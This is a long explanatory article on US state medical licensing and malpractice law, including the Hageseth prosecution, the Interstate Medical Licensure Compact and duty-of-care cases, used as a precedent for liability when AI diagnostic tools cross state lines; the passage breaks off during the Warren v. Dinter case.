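# Telemedicine licensing and malpractice law as a precedent for liability when AI diagnostic tools are used across US state lines

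## What changes in law when a diagnosis crosses a state line?

Telemedicine is medical care at a distance, such as a video visit, advice over the telephone, or the reading of an X-ray taken in another town. Its legal difficulties in the United States come mostly from geography. Each state decides who may practise medicine on patients within its borders and has its own law on what a patient can recover after careless treatment, so a diagnosis that crosses a state line can fall under two sets of rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that suggest or make diagnoses raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a company in one state can sell a single tool to hospitals, or directly to patients, in all fifty. When such a tool is wrong and a patient is harmed, somebody has to work out which state's rules apply and who pays.

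### Who makes the rules

State medical boards regulate physicians under each state's Medical Practice Act. *State Medical Licenses Without Borders* (Parker, 2026) explains that, unless an exception or waiver applies, a physician must complete the licensing process of every state in which he or she has a patient. The patient's state is where the patient physically is at the time of care, so a Florida resident who falls ill on holiday in Maine is a patient in Maine. *Getting started with licensure*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), states the requirement a little more loosely, saying the clinician must be "licensed or legally permitted to practice" where the patient is. The words "legally permitted" cover interstate compacts, registrations and exceptions for consultation, which make up a good deal of telemedicine law.

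Most states treat the patient's location as the place of care, so a physician who telephones advice to a patient in another state without a licence there is technically practising unlicensed. Everyday practice was always looser than this rule. LSU Law's *Traditional Electronic Physician–Patient Relationships* gives the example of Kansas City, which is divided by the line between Kansas and Missouri. Physicians there know they need a second licence to open an office across the line, but none hesitates to advise a patient across it by telephone. Licensing agencies have tolerated such calls when they supplement an ordinary face-to-face relationship in the physician's own state. Telemedicine's promoters, however, wanted to bring physicians to places that had none.

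Injury claims are also mainly a state matter. They fall under tort law, which lets people recover money for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes this law as largely the work of state judges, with legislatures stepping in later. State rules differ partly because states choose to emphasize different goals. Rensberger's *Choice of Law, Medical Malpractice, and Telemedicine* (2000) lists three purposes of malpractice law: discouraging poor care, spreading the cost of bad outcomes, and compensating the injured. A state that cares most about compensation may make liability easy to establish. A state worried that liability drives physicians away may enact a damages cap, a statutory limit on what a claimant can recover. Patients harmed by the same misread scan can therefore recover quite different sums in different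 states.

Medical devices are the main exception to state control. States oversee the practice of medicine and the federal government regulates devices, according to a 2026 Law360 report. Some software counts as a device, and federal law can displace some state injury claims over devices. An AI diagnostic tool is hard to classify because a company makes and sells it as it would a device, but its output resembles the judgement for which states require a medical licence.

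### Four questions that people run together

An Ohio physician who wanted a second opinion sent a specimen to a pathologist at Vanderbilt, in Tennessee. The pathologist communicated only with the physician, but the patient later included the pathologist in a malpractice suit. According to Relias Media's *Interstate licensing raises questions in telemedicine*, the Tennessee side then had to work out whether there was any physician–patient relationship, whether an Ohio court had jurisdiction over a physician in Tennessee (it did), and which state's law applied. The remaining basic question is whether the pathologist needed an Ohio licence. Answering "yes" to one of these four questions does not settle the others.

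Licensing law determines whether a clinician may practise on a particular patient, and the state enforces it through its medical board or prosecutors. A duty of care depends on the relationship between clinician and patient, and if someone sues, a court decides whether one existed. A clinician who owed a patient no duty of care cannot have committed malpractice against that patient, however bad the advice. Caryl (1997) observed in an early student note, *Malpractice and Other Legal Issues Preventing the Development of Telemedicine*, that statutes defining telemedicine as the practice of medicine are "not pertinent" to whether a duty exists. Courts look instead at what the clinician did, such as whether they examined the patient, studied the record or took a fee.

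Personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular defendant. Under the federal Constitution, a court has this power over an out-of-state defendant only if the defendant has deliberate contacts with the state, the claim relates to those contacts, and it is reasonable to make the defendant answer there. Choice of law is the court's decision about which state's law governs a dispute when more than one plausibly could. A Washington court with jurisdiction may therefore apply another state's law, though defendants often assume it will apply Washington's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that assumption in *Cox v. Gritman Medical Center* (2026). An Idaho physician had treated a Washington resident in Idaho for six years and had repeatedly sent her prescriptions to Washington pharmacies. The patient died in 2022, allegedly of an overdose of those drugs. The physician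 argued, among other things, that a suit in Washington would be unfair because Washington law protects doctors less than Idaho law does. The court allowed the suit to proceed in Washington but noted that Idaho law "may well govern the merits."

A state's courts can also have jurisdiction over a doctor who is not licensed there. The *Cox* judges relied on a 1984 decision of their own court, *Cubbage v. Merchant*, which let a California patient sue Arizona doctors in California even though the doctors were licensed only in Arizona.

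### An unlicensed physician is not automatically negligent

Licensing and negligence are separate legal questions. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Martin v. Carbide & Carbon Chemicals Corp* (1946), a worker at a company dispensary in Oak Ridge slipped on a polished floor. By her account, one dispensary physician correctly found a hernia, but two others overruled him and called it a muscle sprain. None of the three had a Tennessee licence, and the one physician who did refused to examine her. She sued for $100,000, arguing that an examination by a physician without a Tennessee licence was itself an assault and battery. She did not allege that anyone had been careless or incompetent. She lost because the court would not infer negligence from a missing licence and she had offered no other basis for finding it.

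The Tennessee judges relied on the New York Court of Appeals' *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a woman became paralysed after nine sessions with an unlicensed chiropractor. She won $10,000 at trial, after the judge told the jurors they could count the lack of a licence as some evidence of negligence. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. Judge Lehman reasoned that a licence "confers no additional skill", so the patient had to prove that a lack of skill or care caused her injury, as she would against a licensed practitioner. By the same reasoning, a licence does not protect patients from carelessness, so a careless physician cannot use it as a defence.

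Judge Crane's dissent is hard to dismiss. He argued that a court should not measure this man by the standard of a licensed physician, because the legislature had forbidden him to practise at all in order to prevent injuries like this one. New York's legislature has since adopted a similar view. The state's rules of evidence, published by the New York State Senate, now make unauthorised practice "prima facie evidence of negligence" where the treatment helped to cause the injury, which is enough to prove negligence unless the defendant rebuts it. On its wording, the rule would apply even to a physician with a clean New Jersey licence who treats a New York patient by video, unless an exception in New York's licensing law authorised the treatment. LSU Law's *Negligence Per Se* gives the more usual position, which is that practising without a current licence cannot by itself establish negligence,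 although breaking a safety statute can, as when a driver without headlights hits a child at night.

The disagreement matters for AI because software does not hold a medical licence. Under the *Brown* majority's approach, the lack of a licence alone would not be evidence that a particular diagnosis was careless, but under Crane's it might be strong evidence.

### Malpractice and product liability

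Malpractice is professional negligence. The patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty and breached it, that they were injured, and that the breach caused the injury. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection was direct enough to make liability fair. Physicians owe more than the ordinary care of a sensible person. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must meet the standard prevailing in the medical community. Malpractice is easy to prove when a surgeon amputates the wrong leg. It is much harder to prove when a radiologist misses a tumour, because the patient must show that a competent radiologist would have seen it and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. An employer may also have to pay for its employees' negligence at work, which is one way a hospital can be liable.

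Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller liable for injuries caused by a defective product. In its strict form, the seller is liable however careful it was. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the spread of strict liability from the 1960s made these claims substantially easier to win, and many states restricted them from the 1980s. One argument for strict liability is that a business can bear the loss or insure against it better than the injured person can. But even if courts treat diagnostic software as a "product", which is disputed, strict liability may not help patients much, because a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. If a tool misreads five scans in 100 and the alternatives misread more,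 a court may find that the tool is not defective. *Explainability matters*, a 2025 paper on liability rules in healthcare, suggests that when a defect is too hard to prove, patients may pursue the clinician instead because it is easier.

### Tools that advise and tools that act

How much of the malpractice model fits an AI tool depends heavily on whether a clinician reviews the tool's output before anyone acts on it. Advisory AI gets that review, as when a program marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist to look at. Autonomous AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes before a clinician has reviewed the specific output. Approving the system in advance, or auditing a sample of its decisions each week, does not count as reviewing the decision that hurt the patient.

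Software can already examine images of the retina for diabetic eye disease and return a result by itself. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (2025) calls this exam a pioneering precedent for medical AI in liability, regulation and payment. Utah also has an experimental programme in which AI chatbots renew certain prescriptions autonomously. Law360 reports that the state's medical licensing board wants the programme stopped, arguing that only licensed doctors can prescribe.

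Federal device law draws a similar but not identical distinction. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the criteria. One criterion is that the maker intends the clinician to be able to check the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), adds that software still meeting the definition remains subject to the agency's policies, including software for patients and caregivers. An advisory tool can still be a device, because the federal test depends on what the maker intends and what the clinician can check, while a tool's advisory status depends on what happens to each output.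 Both tests share a weakness, since a radiologist who clicks "accept" on every output is still, on paper, using advisory AI.

### Three situations

The developer is the company that builds the tool or the model inside it, and the deployer is the hospital, practice or telehealth company that puts the tool into use. Three situations raise different problems. They differ in where these parties are and whether there is a clinician.

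- **Situation A.** A local clinician uses a tool from another state. Patient and clinician are both in Ohio, say, and the developer is in California.
- **Situation B.** A remote clinician uses such a tool on a patient in a third state. The clinician is now in Tennessee, the patient is still in Ohio and the developer is still in California.
- **Situation C.** A patient uses the tool directly, with no clinician involved.

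In situation A, the clinician is in a familiar position, with an Ohio licence, an Ohio patient and a case that an Ohio court will hear. Only the developer is from out of state. Situation B adds the developer to the usual problems of telemedicine, and may also bring in conflicting state rules about AI. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (2026) reports that psychologists can now practise across state lines under PSYPACT, a compact in effect in 43 jurisdictions, but that those jurisdictions differ on which AI tools a therapist may use. The clinician may not have chosen the tool, or even know that it is built into the records system. Situation C removes the clinician, on whom malpractice law centres. There is no licence to check and no clinician's duty for a court to examine, which leaves the developer and perhaps a deployer as possible defendants.

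Situations A and B often involve advisory AI, but a clinic can just as easily install an autonomous eye exam. In situation C, any tool that diagnoses is autonomous by definition.

### Why anyone looks to telemedicine

Apart from telemedicine law, courts have very little that deals with medical judgement from outside the patient's state. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that suits against doctors and hospitals follow established patterns, while courts have hardly any precedents for mistakes made by AI. Telemedicine was once in much the same position. In 1997 Caryl could report no telemedicine malpractice cases and had to reason from disputes over telephone consultations between physicians. Rensberger defended that method three years later, arguing that telemedicine followed from the telegraph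 and the telephone, and that lawyers could adapt existing rules to it without inventing new ones.

Telemedicine precedent may mostly fit advisory AI tools, because a clinician still makes the decision. It is harder to extend to tools that make decisions themselves, because each earlier technology improved how one person consulted another. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* identifies an assumption in traditional healthcare law that licensed professionals and institutions make the decisions and can answer for the errors. The telephone didn't challenge that assumption, because there was always a physician on the call.

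## How do states license physicians who treat their residents from elsewhere?

Licensing law treats remote care as happening where the patient is. If states had chosen the physician's location instead, residents of a strict state could have been treated under a lax state's standards, and their complaints about bad treatment would have gone to the medical board in the physician's state, which has less reason to protect out-of-state patients.

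The rule has some odd results. A patient who drives across the state line before joining a video call has changed which licence the physician needs, although nothing about the medicine is different. A physician with patients in ten states needs permission from all ten, and any of those patients may go on holiday to an eleventh. States have therefore created several alternatives to the full licence, and much of telemedicine licensing law concerns who may use them. (Clinicians at the federal Department of Veterans Affairs are a special case, because a federal rule overrides state licensing for them.)

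### The prosecution of Christian Hageseth

In June 2005 John McKay, a Stanford student living in San Mateo County, California, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from a website based outside the United States. According to Presiding Justice Kline in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), the site's operators sent McKay's questionnaire to a company with headquarters in Florida and a server in Texas. That company forwarded it to its "physician subcontractor", Christian Hageseth, in Fort Collins, Colorado. Hageseth read the answers and wrote a prescription, and a pharmacy in Biloxi, Mississippi, mailed the drug to McKay's home. Hageseth never communicated directly with anyone in California. Several weeks later McKay, who was 19, killed himself.

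The Medical Board of California investigated and referred the matter to the county's district attorney, who charged Hageseth with the felony of practising medicine without a California licence. Hageseth argued that no part of the offence had happened in California, because he had finished practising medicine when he wrote the prescription in Colorado, and someone else had filled it in Mississippi.

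The California Court of Appeal let the prosecution go ahead. An 1872 statute allows the state to punish an offence that someone begins elsewhere and completes in California through an agent or "any other means proceeding directly from said defendant". The court read the statute in light of a 1911 US Supreme Court opinion, which allows a state to punish acts committed outside its borders if they were intended to cause harm inside the state and did. An older case had made the same point about a man who stands in South Carolina and fires into Georgia.

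Kline explained that the crime of unlicensed practice does not require an injury, so McKay's death was not the harm in question. The law exists to protect Californians from treatment by people who are incompetent or who have never submitted to the state's regulation. On that reasoning, it was enough that Hageseth prescribed for someone he knew to be a California resident, knowing that the drug would go there, and he could have faced the same charge even if McKay had recovered.

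Hageseth also argued that out-of-state physicians had no notice that such conduct was unlawful. The judges rejected this argument because a licensed doctor should know that prescribing is practising medicine. They took more seriously his point that prosecution would not deter online prescribers, who usually conceal their names and locations. Finally, he warned that the ruling would discourage physicians from offering Californians useful help over the internet, a complaint repeated in lawsuits of the 2020s.

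Lawyers disagreed about the ruling at the time. A FindLaw commentary argued that a uniform federal law would be simpler than fighting over which state's law applies. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, suggested that Hageseth had missed his best argument, the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from burdening interstate trade too heavily even where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

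Hageseth pleaded no contest to the felony in February 2009 (UPI, 2009). He served his sentence in Colorado and had to reimburse the medical board $4,000 for its investigation (American Medical News, 2009). His case was extreme because he had never examined the patient and, by his own acknowledgement, Colorado had restricted his licence over other internet prescribing (American Medical News, 2006). A cancer specialist who phones a former patient is far more sympathetic, but the basic offence is the same. The maximum penalty for practising in California without a licence is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and it applies to doctors licensed in other states, according to the federal court's order in *Sean McBride et al. v. Hawkins* (2024).

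### Full licences, limited licences and consultations

The surest way for an out-of-state physician to treat a state's residents is to hold a full licence there. For a physician already licensed elsewhere, getting another licence is mostly paperwork. New Jersey waives the examination if the first state's standards are substantially equivalent, but still requires forms, a background check and fees, according to Judge Hardiman (2026), in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*. The plaintiffs in that case put the fees at $550 and the average wait at three months. The cost grows with each additional state. Shannon MacDonald, a Massachusetts oncologist and the lead plaintiff, told the columnist Lopez (2026), in *The doctor who helped save her is in another state*, that licences in every state would cost her about $90,000, plus periodic renewals.

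The Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, tried to make licensing across state lines easier in 1996 with a model act for states to copy. It proposed a special-purpose licence that covered only practice across state lines. A physician with a full licence in one state could obtain it in another, could not use it to see patients there in person, and accepted discipline by the patient's state. Only a handful of states, including Alabama, adopted anything like it, and several later dropped it. The scheme was weak because a physician still had to apply to each state separately, and most states had no such licence to apply for.

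Under the consultation exception, an out-of-state physician can advise a locally licensed one without applying for a local licence, but states limit this in different ways. Alabama lets an out-of-state physician help occasionally without a licence, up to ten days or ten patients a year. Florida's telehealth statute, The Florida Senate's *Use of telehealth to provide services* (2026), exempts an out-of-state consultant if a Florida-licensed professional has "ultimate authority over the diagnosis and care of the patient". In California, the consultant may not have the final say on the patient's care or primary diagnosis, and may not open an office in the state, give orders or take calls from patients there.

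These limits suit a second opinion on a scan much better than follow-up care. Marc Berman, who chairs the relevant committee of the California Assembly, told Lopez that a specialist in another state can already hold a video conference with the patient and the patient's local doctor together. MacDonald responded that she had 35 patients in clinic that day, and that arranging such a call with an equally busy doctor in another state would be complicated. Advisory AI resembles this arrangement more than any other in licensing law, because an outside source offers an opinion and a local clinician decides.

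### Registration in Florida

Telehealth registration lets a remote physician take charge of a patient's care. Florida's scheme, enacted in 2019 as section 456.47 of the Florida Statutes, is unusually detailed. An applicant needs an active, unencumbered licence, substantially similar to Florida's own, from another US jurisdiction. Any discipline relating to that licence in the past five years disqualifies the applicant, as does a pending investigation or a revocation anywhere. Florida checks the application against the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. The board must register an applicant who meets these requirements, regardless of whether the state needs more physicians in the applicant's specialty.

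Florida's registration for out-of-state telehealth providers is narrower than a licence. Registrants may not open an office in Florida or treat anyone there in person. Like Florida's own telehealth providers, they may prescribe Schedule II drugs, the most tightly controlled drugs in medical use, only for psychiatric disorders or for patients in hospitals, hospices and nursing homes. They must also meet Florida's standard of care for in-person treatment. If another state restricts or disciplines them, they must tell the Florida board within five business days, and the board can suspend or revoke their registration.

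Some of Florida's registration conditions concern lawsuits more than competence. Each registrant must appoint an agent in Florida to receive legal papers. Registrants must also carry liability insurance, or show another ability to pay, that meets at least the level Florida requires of its own practitioners and covers patients outside the registrant's home state. The health department publishes the agent's name and address, the insurer, the policy limits, and whether the policy covers claims that arise in Florida. The registrant's website must link to that page. The statute treats care as happening where the patient is or in the patient's home county. Patients may sue in their home county or in Leon County, where the state capital is. Indiana goes further by requiring out-of-state telehealth providers to agree in advance to the jurisdiction of its courts.

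Licensing laws seldom do this much to help injured patients collect compensation. But Florida's protections apply only to out-of-state providers who register, and the state exempts those who respond to an emergency or consult with a Florida professional who remains in charge. An out-of-state radiologist who reads a Floridian's scan at a local doctor's request and makes a mistake therefore need not have appointed an agent or bought the cover that registration requires.

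### The pandemic waivers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many states suspended some of their licensing rules. New Jersey let out-of-state physicians treat existing patients by telemedicine without a New Jersey licence, and let them treat new patients for COVID-19. It also waived the application fees for temporary licences, which qualified physicians could get within 24 hours. In Healio's *‘Across state lines’* (2024), MacDonald says video appointments let her patients have a spouse beside them if the news was bad. Some had previously flown to follow-up appointments alone because they could not afford childcare and a second plane ticket.

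Many states then restored their old rules, and by January 2024 New Jersey was one of 30 that limited interstate telemedicine, according to Healio. The plaintiffs in MacDonald's case alleged that two years of relaxed licensing in New Jersey had caused no harm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a missed diagnosis can take years to discover and people may not connect it to the relaxed rules. Still, the allegation makes it fair to ask what the stricter rule prevents.

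California has kept a narrow licensing exception for patients with life-threatening conditions. Lopez describes a woman who went to Houston for treatment of an aggressive thyroid cancer and then had lawful video appointments with her oncologist there. The exception stopped covering her once she was in remission, so she now has to travel to Texas. She and her husband proposed a bill to cover patients in remission, which passed the state Senate in 2026 but failed in the Assembly. The medical board and the California Medical Association opposed it, arguing that out-of-state doctors might not know California's laws and standards of care, and that the board would struggle to oversee or discipline them.

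### How the Compact works

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact expressly affirms the patient-location rule and speeds up the licensing paperwork. IMLCC's *FY2025 Annual Report*, from the commission that runs the Compact, stresses that there is no single licence that is valid everywhere, though the Compact's name suggests one. The process has five parts.

1. The physician names a state of principal licence. This must be a member state where the physician already holds a full licence and has a real connection, such as a home, an employer or at least a quarter of the practice.
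2. That state's board checks eligibility. The physician must have passed the licensing examinations within a limited number of attempts, completed residency training and obtained specialty certification. A disciplinary record, a criminal conviction or a current investigation is disqualifying.
3. If the board is satisfied after a background check, it issues a letter of qualification, which vouches for the physician to the other members.
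4. The physician chooses the states to practise in and pays each one's fee. Each state then issues its own full licence, which the physician must renew under that state's rules.
5. The boards share discipline. If the principal state suspends or revokes its licence, the physician's licences in the other member states automatically take the same status. If a different member does so, the rest are suspended for 90 days while their boards investigate.

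The eligibility test is stricter than the one for ordinary licensing, so a physician with an old problem on their record has to apply to each state in the usual way. The process is quick for those who qualify. According to the commission's report, about half receive their letter within 30 days, and about half receive all the licences they asked for within seven days.

Use of the Compact has grown rapidly since its first licence, in April 2017, let a Wisconsin physician practise in Colorado. Members issued three licences that month. The American Medical Association's guide *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?* reports that they issued 3,633 in March 2026. By August 2026 the members were 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. The commission's slides from that month, IMLCC (2026), count more than 65,000 physicians and 220,000 licences, and attribute nearly a quarter of all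 new physician licences to the Compact.

Six states were still outside the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, including California, the most populous. In July 2026, the Center for Connected Health Policy's state-by-state tracker, *Licensure Compacts*, listed no licensing compact of any kind for California. An April 2025 poster, IMLCC (2025), also listed New York, Massachusetts, Virginia, North Carolina and Alaska as non-members, with bills pending in New York and Massachusetts. North Carolina and Alaska have since joined. After a state passes the law, its board still has to build the process. Connecticut passed its law in 2022 but did not reach full participation until March 2026, according to the law firm Pullman & Comley (2026).

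Boards make some use of the shared discipline. In the year to June 2025, they took 83 actions against licences held by 45 Compact physicians. Principal states also invalidated 31 letters of qualification that they had issued and other states had been relying on. They have invalidated only 61 of about 98,000 letters since 2017, just over half of them in that one year. The commission doesn't explain why so many were in that year. Boards may be checking more carefully after issuing letters or less carefully before.

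Licensing is simpler for nurses than for physicians, who have to apply and pay in every state. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, a nurse's home state issues one multistate licence, which the other member states honour. The New Mexico Legislature's *List of Professional Licensing Compacts* (2025) counts 43 jurisdictions in which nurses can work, in person or remotely, "without obtaining additional licenses". The nurse must still follow the law of the patient's state, and that state can withdraw the right to practise there, but only the home state can act against the licence itself. The patient's state therefore relies on the home state's screening instead of doing its own, which medical boards have so far been unwilling to do for physicians.

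### The constitutional challenges

Two lawsuits have asked federal courts to make states accept physicians' licenses from other states. Pacific Legal Foundation, a public interest law firm, represents the plaintiffs in both. They object to proving again, in each state, what a doctor's home state has already checked, though they do not object to New Jersey or California having standards for physicians.

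MacDonald treats rare childhood cancers with proton radiation at Massachusetts General Hospital. One of her former patients has a yearly scan to check whether his cancer has returned. When a scan showed an anomaly while he was living in New York, she dealt with it by telemedicine. He is now a teenager in New Jersey, where MacDonald has no licence. The Hospitalist reports that she is licensed in six states, and that treating New Jersey residents remotely without a licence there carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. She sued, along with the boy, his father, another patient and Paul Gardner, a Pittsburgh neurosurgeon.

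On 31 August 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the challengers to New Jersey's licensing law, but it accepted much of their case in an opinion by Judge Hardiman. They mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a doctor's conversation with a patient. The court agreed that a diagnosis given by video is speech, and that the law restricts speech because of its content, since whether a doctor breaks the law depends on what the doctor says to a patient. It relied on *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Supreme Court case about therapists and Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, to reject New Jersey's argument that medicine is mostly conduct and that any effect on speech was incidental.

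Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech by content, and few such laws survive it. This licensing law avoided that test because physician licensing has a long history. Henry VIII chartered a body to license London's physicians in 1518, New York and New Jersey had licensing laws before the Revolution, and by 1898 every state had one. Hardiman conceded that the early American laws were weak and that most states repealed them in the Jacksonian era, but he thought more than a century of uniform licensing was enough to set strict scrutiny aside.

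That left, at most, an intermediate test, which asks whether a law restricts substantially more speech than an important public interest requires. The court found that the law passed this test because its burden was slight. By the plaintiffs' own figures, a New Jersey licence obtained through the Compact costs $700 and takes "weeks". MacDonald may not be able to use the Compact, however, because the physician's home state must be a member. News From The States described Massachusetts as a member when it reported the ruling, but the commission's 2025 poster showed only a pending bill there. In March 2026 the commission was still presenting the Compact to a Massachusetts telehealth task force, in slides titled *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure*.

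The court rejected the other claims more easily. It found no discrimination against out-of-state doctors, since a New Jersey specialist with patients in many states carries the same burden as a Massachusetts one. The father lacked standing to claim a right to direct his son's medical care, because another worrying scan was only a possibility. The plaintiffs also argued that the law burdened interstate trade too heavily, citing a few extra weeks, several hundred dollars and some administrative work. The court could not see how that would affect the national market for specialists.

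This reasoning is weak because it considers the burden one state at a time. A $550 fee is small for a hospital specialist, and every state can truthfully call its own share modest, but the fees and other costs for the whole country add up to $90,000. A complaint with evidence of the cumulative cost might do better. New Jersey's rule stands for now, though the full Third Circuit or the Supreme Court could still take up the case.

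The California suit began in May 2024. Plaintiff Sean McBride, a radiation oncologist in New York, wants to consult by video with Californians before and after they travel to him for treatment. His co-plaintiff, Shellye Horowitz, has haemophilia and lives in a remote part of northern California, but her specialists are in Portland, Oregon. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges California’s unconstitutional telehealth restrictions* describes her choice as 14-hour drives or no care, although she could presumably look for an Oregon specialist willing to get a California licence.

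A federal district court dismissed the complaint in November 2024 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend parts of it. CTeL's *California's Medical Licensing Law Challenged* quotes the judge as saying that California's rules are "the same for all doctors, no matter where they live". The judge also classed the consultations as treatment. *McBride v. Lawson*, a supporting brief in the appeal from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this a clear error because the doctor and patient only want to talk. *Chiles* has since made this part of the ruling look vulnerable. *'Gay Conversion' Ruling Nixes Telehealth Ban, 9th Circ. Told* (Clough, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer pressed the point before the Ninth Circuit on 13 April 2026.

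The Ninth Circuit appears not to have decided the appeal yet. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind it, but shows how the court could accept that medical advice is speech and still uphold the licensing requirement. If the Ninth Circuit instead strikes down California's rule, the two appeals courts would disagree about a requirement that nearly every state has, and the Supreme Court would be much more likely to take up the issue.

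### What a licence is worth to an injured patient

Licensing lets the patient's state check physicians before they treat patients and punish them afterwards if necessary. It also records the name and address of the person giving the advice. That mattered in the Hageseth case, where the patient had dealt with a foreign website and a medical board had to investigate to trace the prescription back through Mississippi and Florida to Colorado.

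A medical board can suspend a physician, but it does not award damages to the patient. The $4,000 that Hageseth had to pay went to the Medical Board of California. McKay's parents filed a separate wrongful-death suit against the physician, the pharmacy and the Florida company, according to Pharmacy Times (2008). In such a suit, the missing licence does not by itself establish negligence, so the family has to prove it separately.

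Berman blurred this distinction when he defended his vote against the California bill by saying that if an out-of-state doctor commits malpractice, "there's no recourse for the California patient." He has a point about the medical board, which cannot take away a licence it never issued, but his claim is much too strong when applied to lawsuits. As *Cubbage v. Merchent* showed, Californians can sometimes sue out-of-state doctors in California even if those doctors have no California licence.

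Berman's argument would be stronger if it were about collecting compensation. A licensed physician is probably easier to find and more likely to have insurance that covers the claim, whereas an insurer may refuse to pay for care that the physician had no legal permission to give. But many states let fully licensed physicians practise without malpractice insurance, so a patient can win against one and still struggle to collect. The licence also doesn't determine how much the patient can win. If an Ohio patient sues a Tennessee physician licensed in both states, a court still has to decide which state's damages cap applies.

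## Who bears the malpractice risk of a remote consultation?

The choice between Ohio's damages cap and Tennessee's matters only if the Tennessee physician owed the Ohio patient a duty of care. A physician who sees the patient by video almost always owes that duty, but one who answers a colleague's question over the telephone usually doesn't, even if the answer is badly wrong. Most disputed cases fall between these two, and courts decide them on details such as whether the physician looked at the test results, took a fee or had the final say.

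### Video visits, consultations and scans

In video care, the remote physician is the treating physician and so bears the most risk. In *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), the Illinois Appellate Court described the physician–patient relationship as one of consent, in which the patient knowingly seeks help and the physician knowingly accepts the patient. An ordinary video appointment fits that description as well as an office visit does. Under a New York ruling, a physician who advises a prospective patient on treatment by telephone can also owe a duty if the patient will foreseeably rely on the advice. *Medical Malpractice Liability for Consulting Physicians* (Haines and Maalouf, 2019), a survey of cases by two lawyers whose firm represents injured patients, cites this ruling.

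Lawsuits over video care are therefore mostly about its quality. In Crittenden Medical's *Coverys Prepares for Post-Pandemic Telehealth Surge*, a risk manager at the malpractice insurer Coverys gives examples such as misjudging a photograph the patient sent or failing to recognize that a video visit should become an in-person one.

Formal consultants also owe the patient a duty. They typically examine the patient or the record, write down an opinion and send a bill. *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* (Zacharias, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) surveys court opinions from all 50 states and describes the law on such consultants as clear. It puts on-call physicians in the same group because they have a professional obligation to take the call, but the case law on them is less clear.

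In a Tennessee case, an emergency physician telephoned the on-call cardiologist about a woman whose chest pain resembled that of her heart attack months earlier. The cardiologist advised that she could go home, and she died within days. Tennessee's highest court let the suit against the cardiologist proceed in 2004, because the emergency physician had called the specialist on duty and asked for direction on her care. In a New York case, a chiropractor called a neurologist seven times about a patient with worsening symptoms, and the neurologist never advised emergency care. The patient had a stroke. The federal judge considered how far the neurologist had exercised his own judgement about the patient, and whether he could foresee that this judgement would determine her treatment.

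A contract may also create the duty. A Texas court found a physician-patient relationship partly because the hospital's bylaws required on-call specialists to treat emergency patients. A Michigan court, faced with a similar argument, held that a physician's contract with a hospital does not necessarily give the patient any rights. So a telehealth company that uses one standard contract for all its physicians may create a duty to patients in one state and not in another.

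Radiologists and pathologists, whom Haines and Maalouf call "invisible" specialists, rarely meet the patients whose scans and slides they read. Courts still find that they owe those patients a duty of care, because someone arranged the reading with the patient's consent or for the patient's benefit. Distance makes almost no difference, since a radiologist in the same hospital usually hasn't met the patient either.

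When a doctor reads a test can matter more for liability than where the doctor is. In a 2008 Illinois case, an on-call internist interpreted a heart tracing only after the emergency department had discharged the patient. Nobody used her report to treat the patient, and the emergency doctors had already seen the same results. The court found that she had owed the patient no duty.

### A call at two in the morning

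*Reynolds* is the usual authority for the rule that informal advice creates no duty. In November 1990, two-year-old Kevin Reynolds fell while jumping on the family couch in Decatur, Illinois, and gradually went limp. At the hospital he had a fever and trouble breathing, but X-rays of his neck looked normal. The paediatrician, Sharon Bonds, suspected an infection and telephoned Thomas Fulbright, a specialist, at home at 2:05 a.m.

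Fulbright asked whether Kevin's neck was stiff. Bonds checked and told him it was. He suggested a spinal tap to look for meningitis or something similar and, by his own account, offered to come in if she wanted him. Bonds performed the tap and left instructions for Fulbright to see Kevin early that morning, but the message never reached him. By the time she discovered this, Fulbright was in a long operation. A second hospital found that Kevin had a spinal cord injury, and he was left quadriplegic.

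Kevin's parents pointed out that the hospital's rules required a consultant to examine the patient and put a signed opinion in the record. Their expert said that Fulbright had fallen below accepted practice by doing neither. The court replied that hospital rules help show whether a physician met the standard of care, which matters only if the physician owed a duty. It said Fulbright "did nothing more than answer an inquiry from a colleague." He had performed no service for Kevin, reviewed no test results and charged nothing.

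The parents' expert criticised Fulbright for not examining the boy or his records, but the lack of an examination was part of the reason he owed the boy no duty of care. This is awkward because a more careful specialist, who had asked for and looked at the X-rays, would have been easier to sue.

### Warren v. Dinter

Susan Warren, aged 54, went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, in August 2014 with abdominal pain, fever and chills. The nurse practitioner who saw her, Sherry Simon, found an unusually high white blood cell count. Simon suspected an infection and thought that Warren needed to be in hospital. She even prepared a letter telling Warren's employer about the hospitalisation. But the clinic and the local hospital belonged to different health systems, and Simon had no power to admit anyone. She telephoned the hospital, which assigned her call at random to Richard Dinter, one of three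 hospitalists on call. (A hospitalist is a physician who looks after patients in hospital.)

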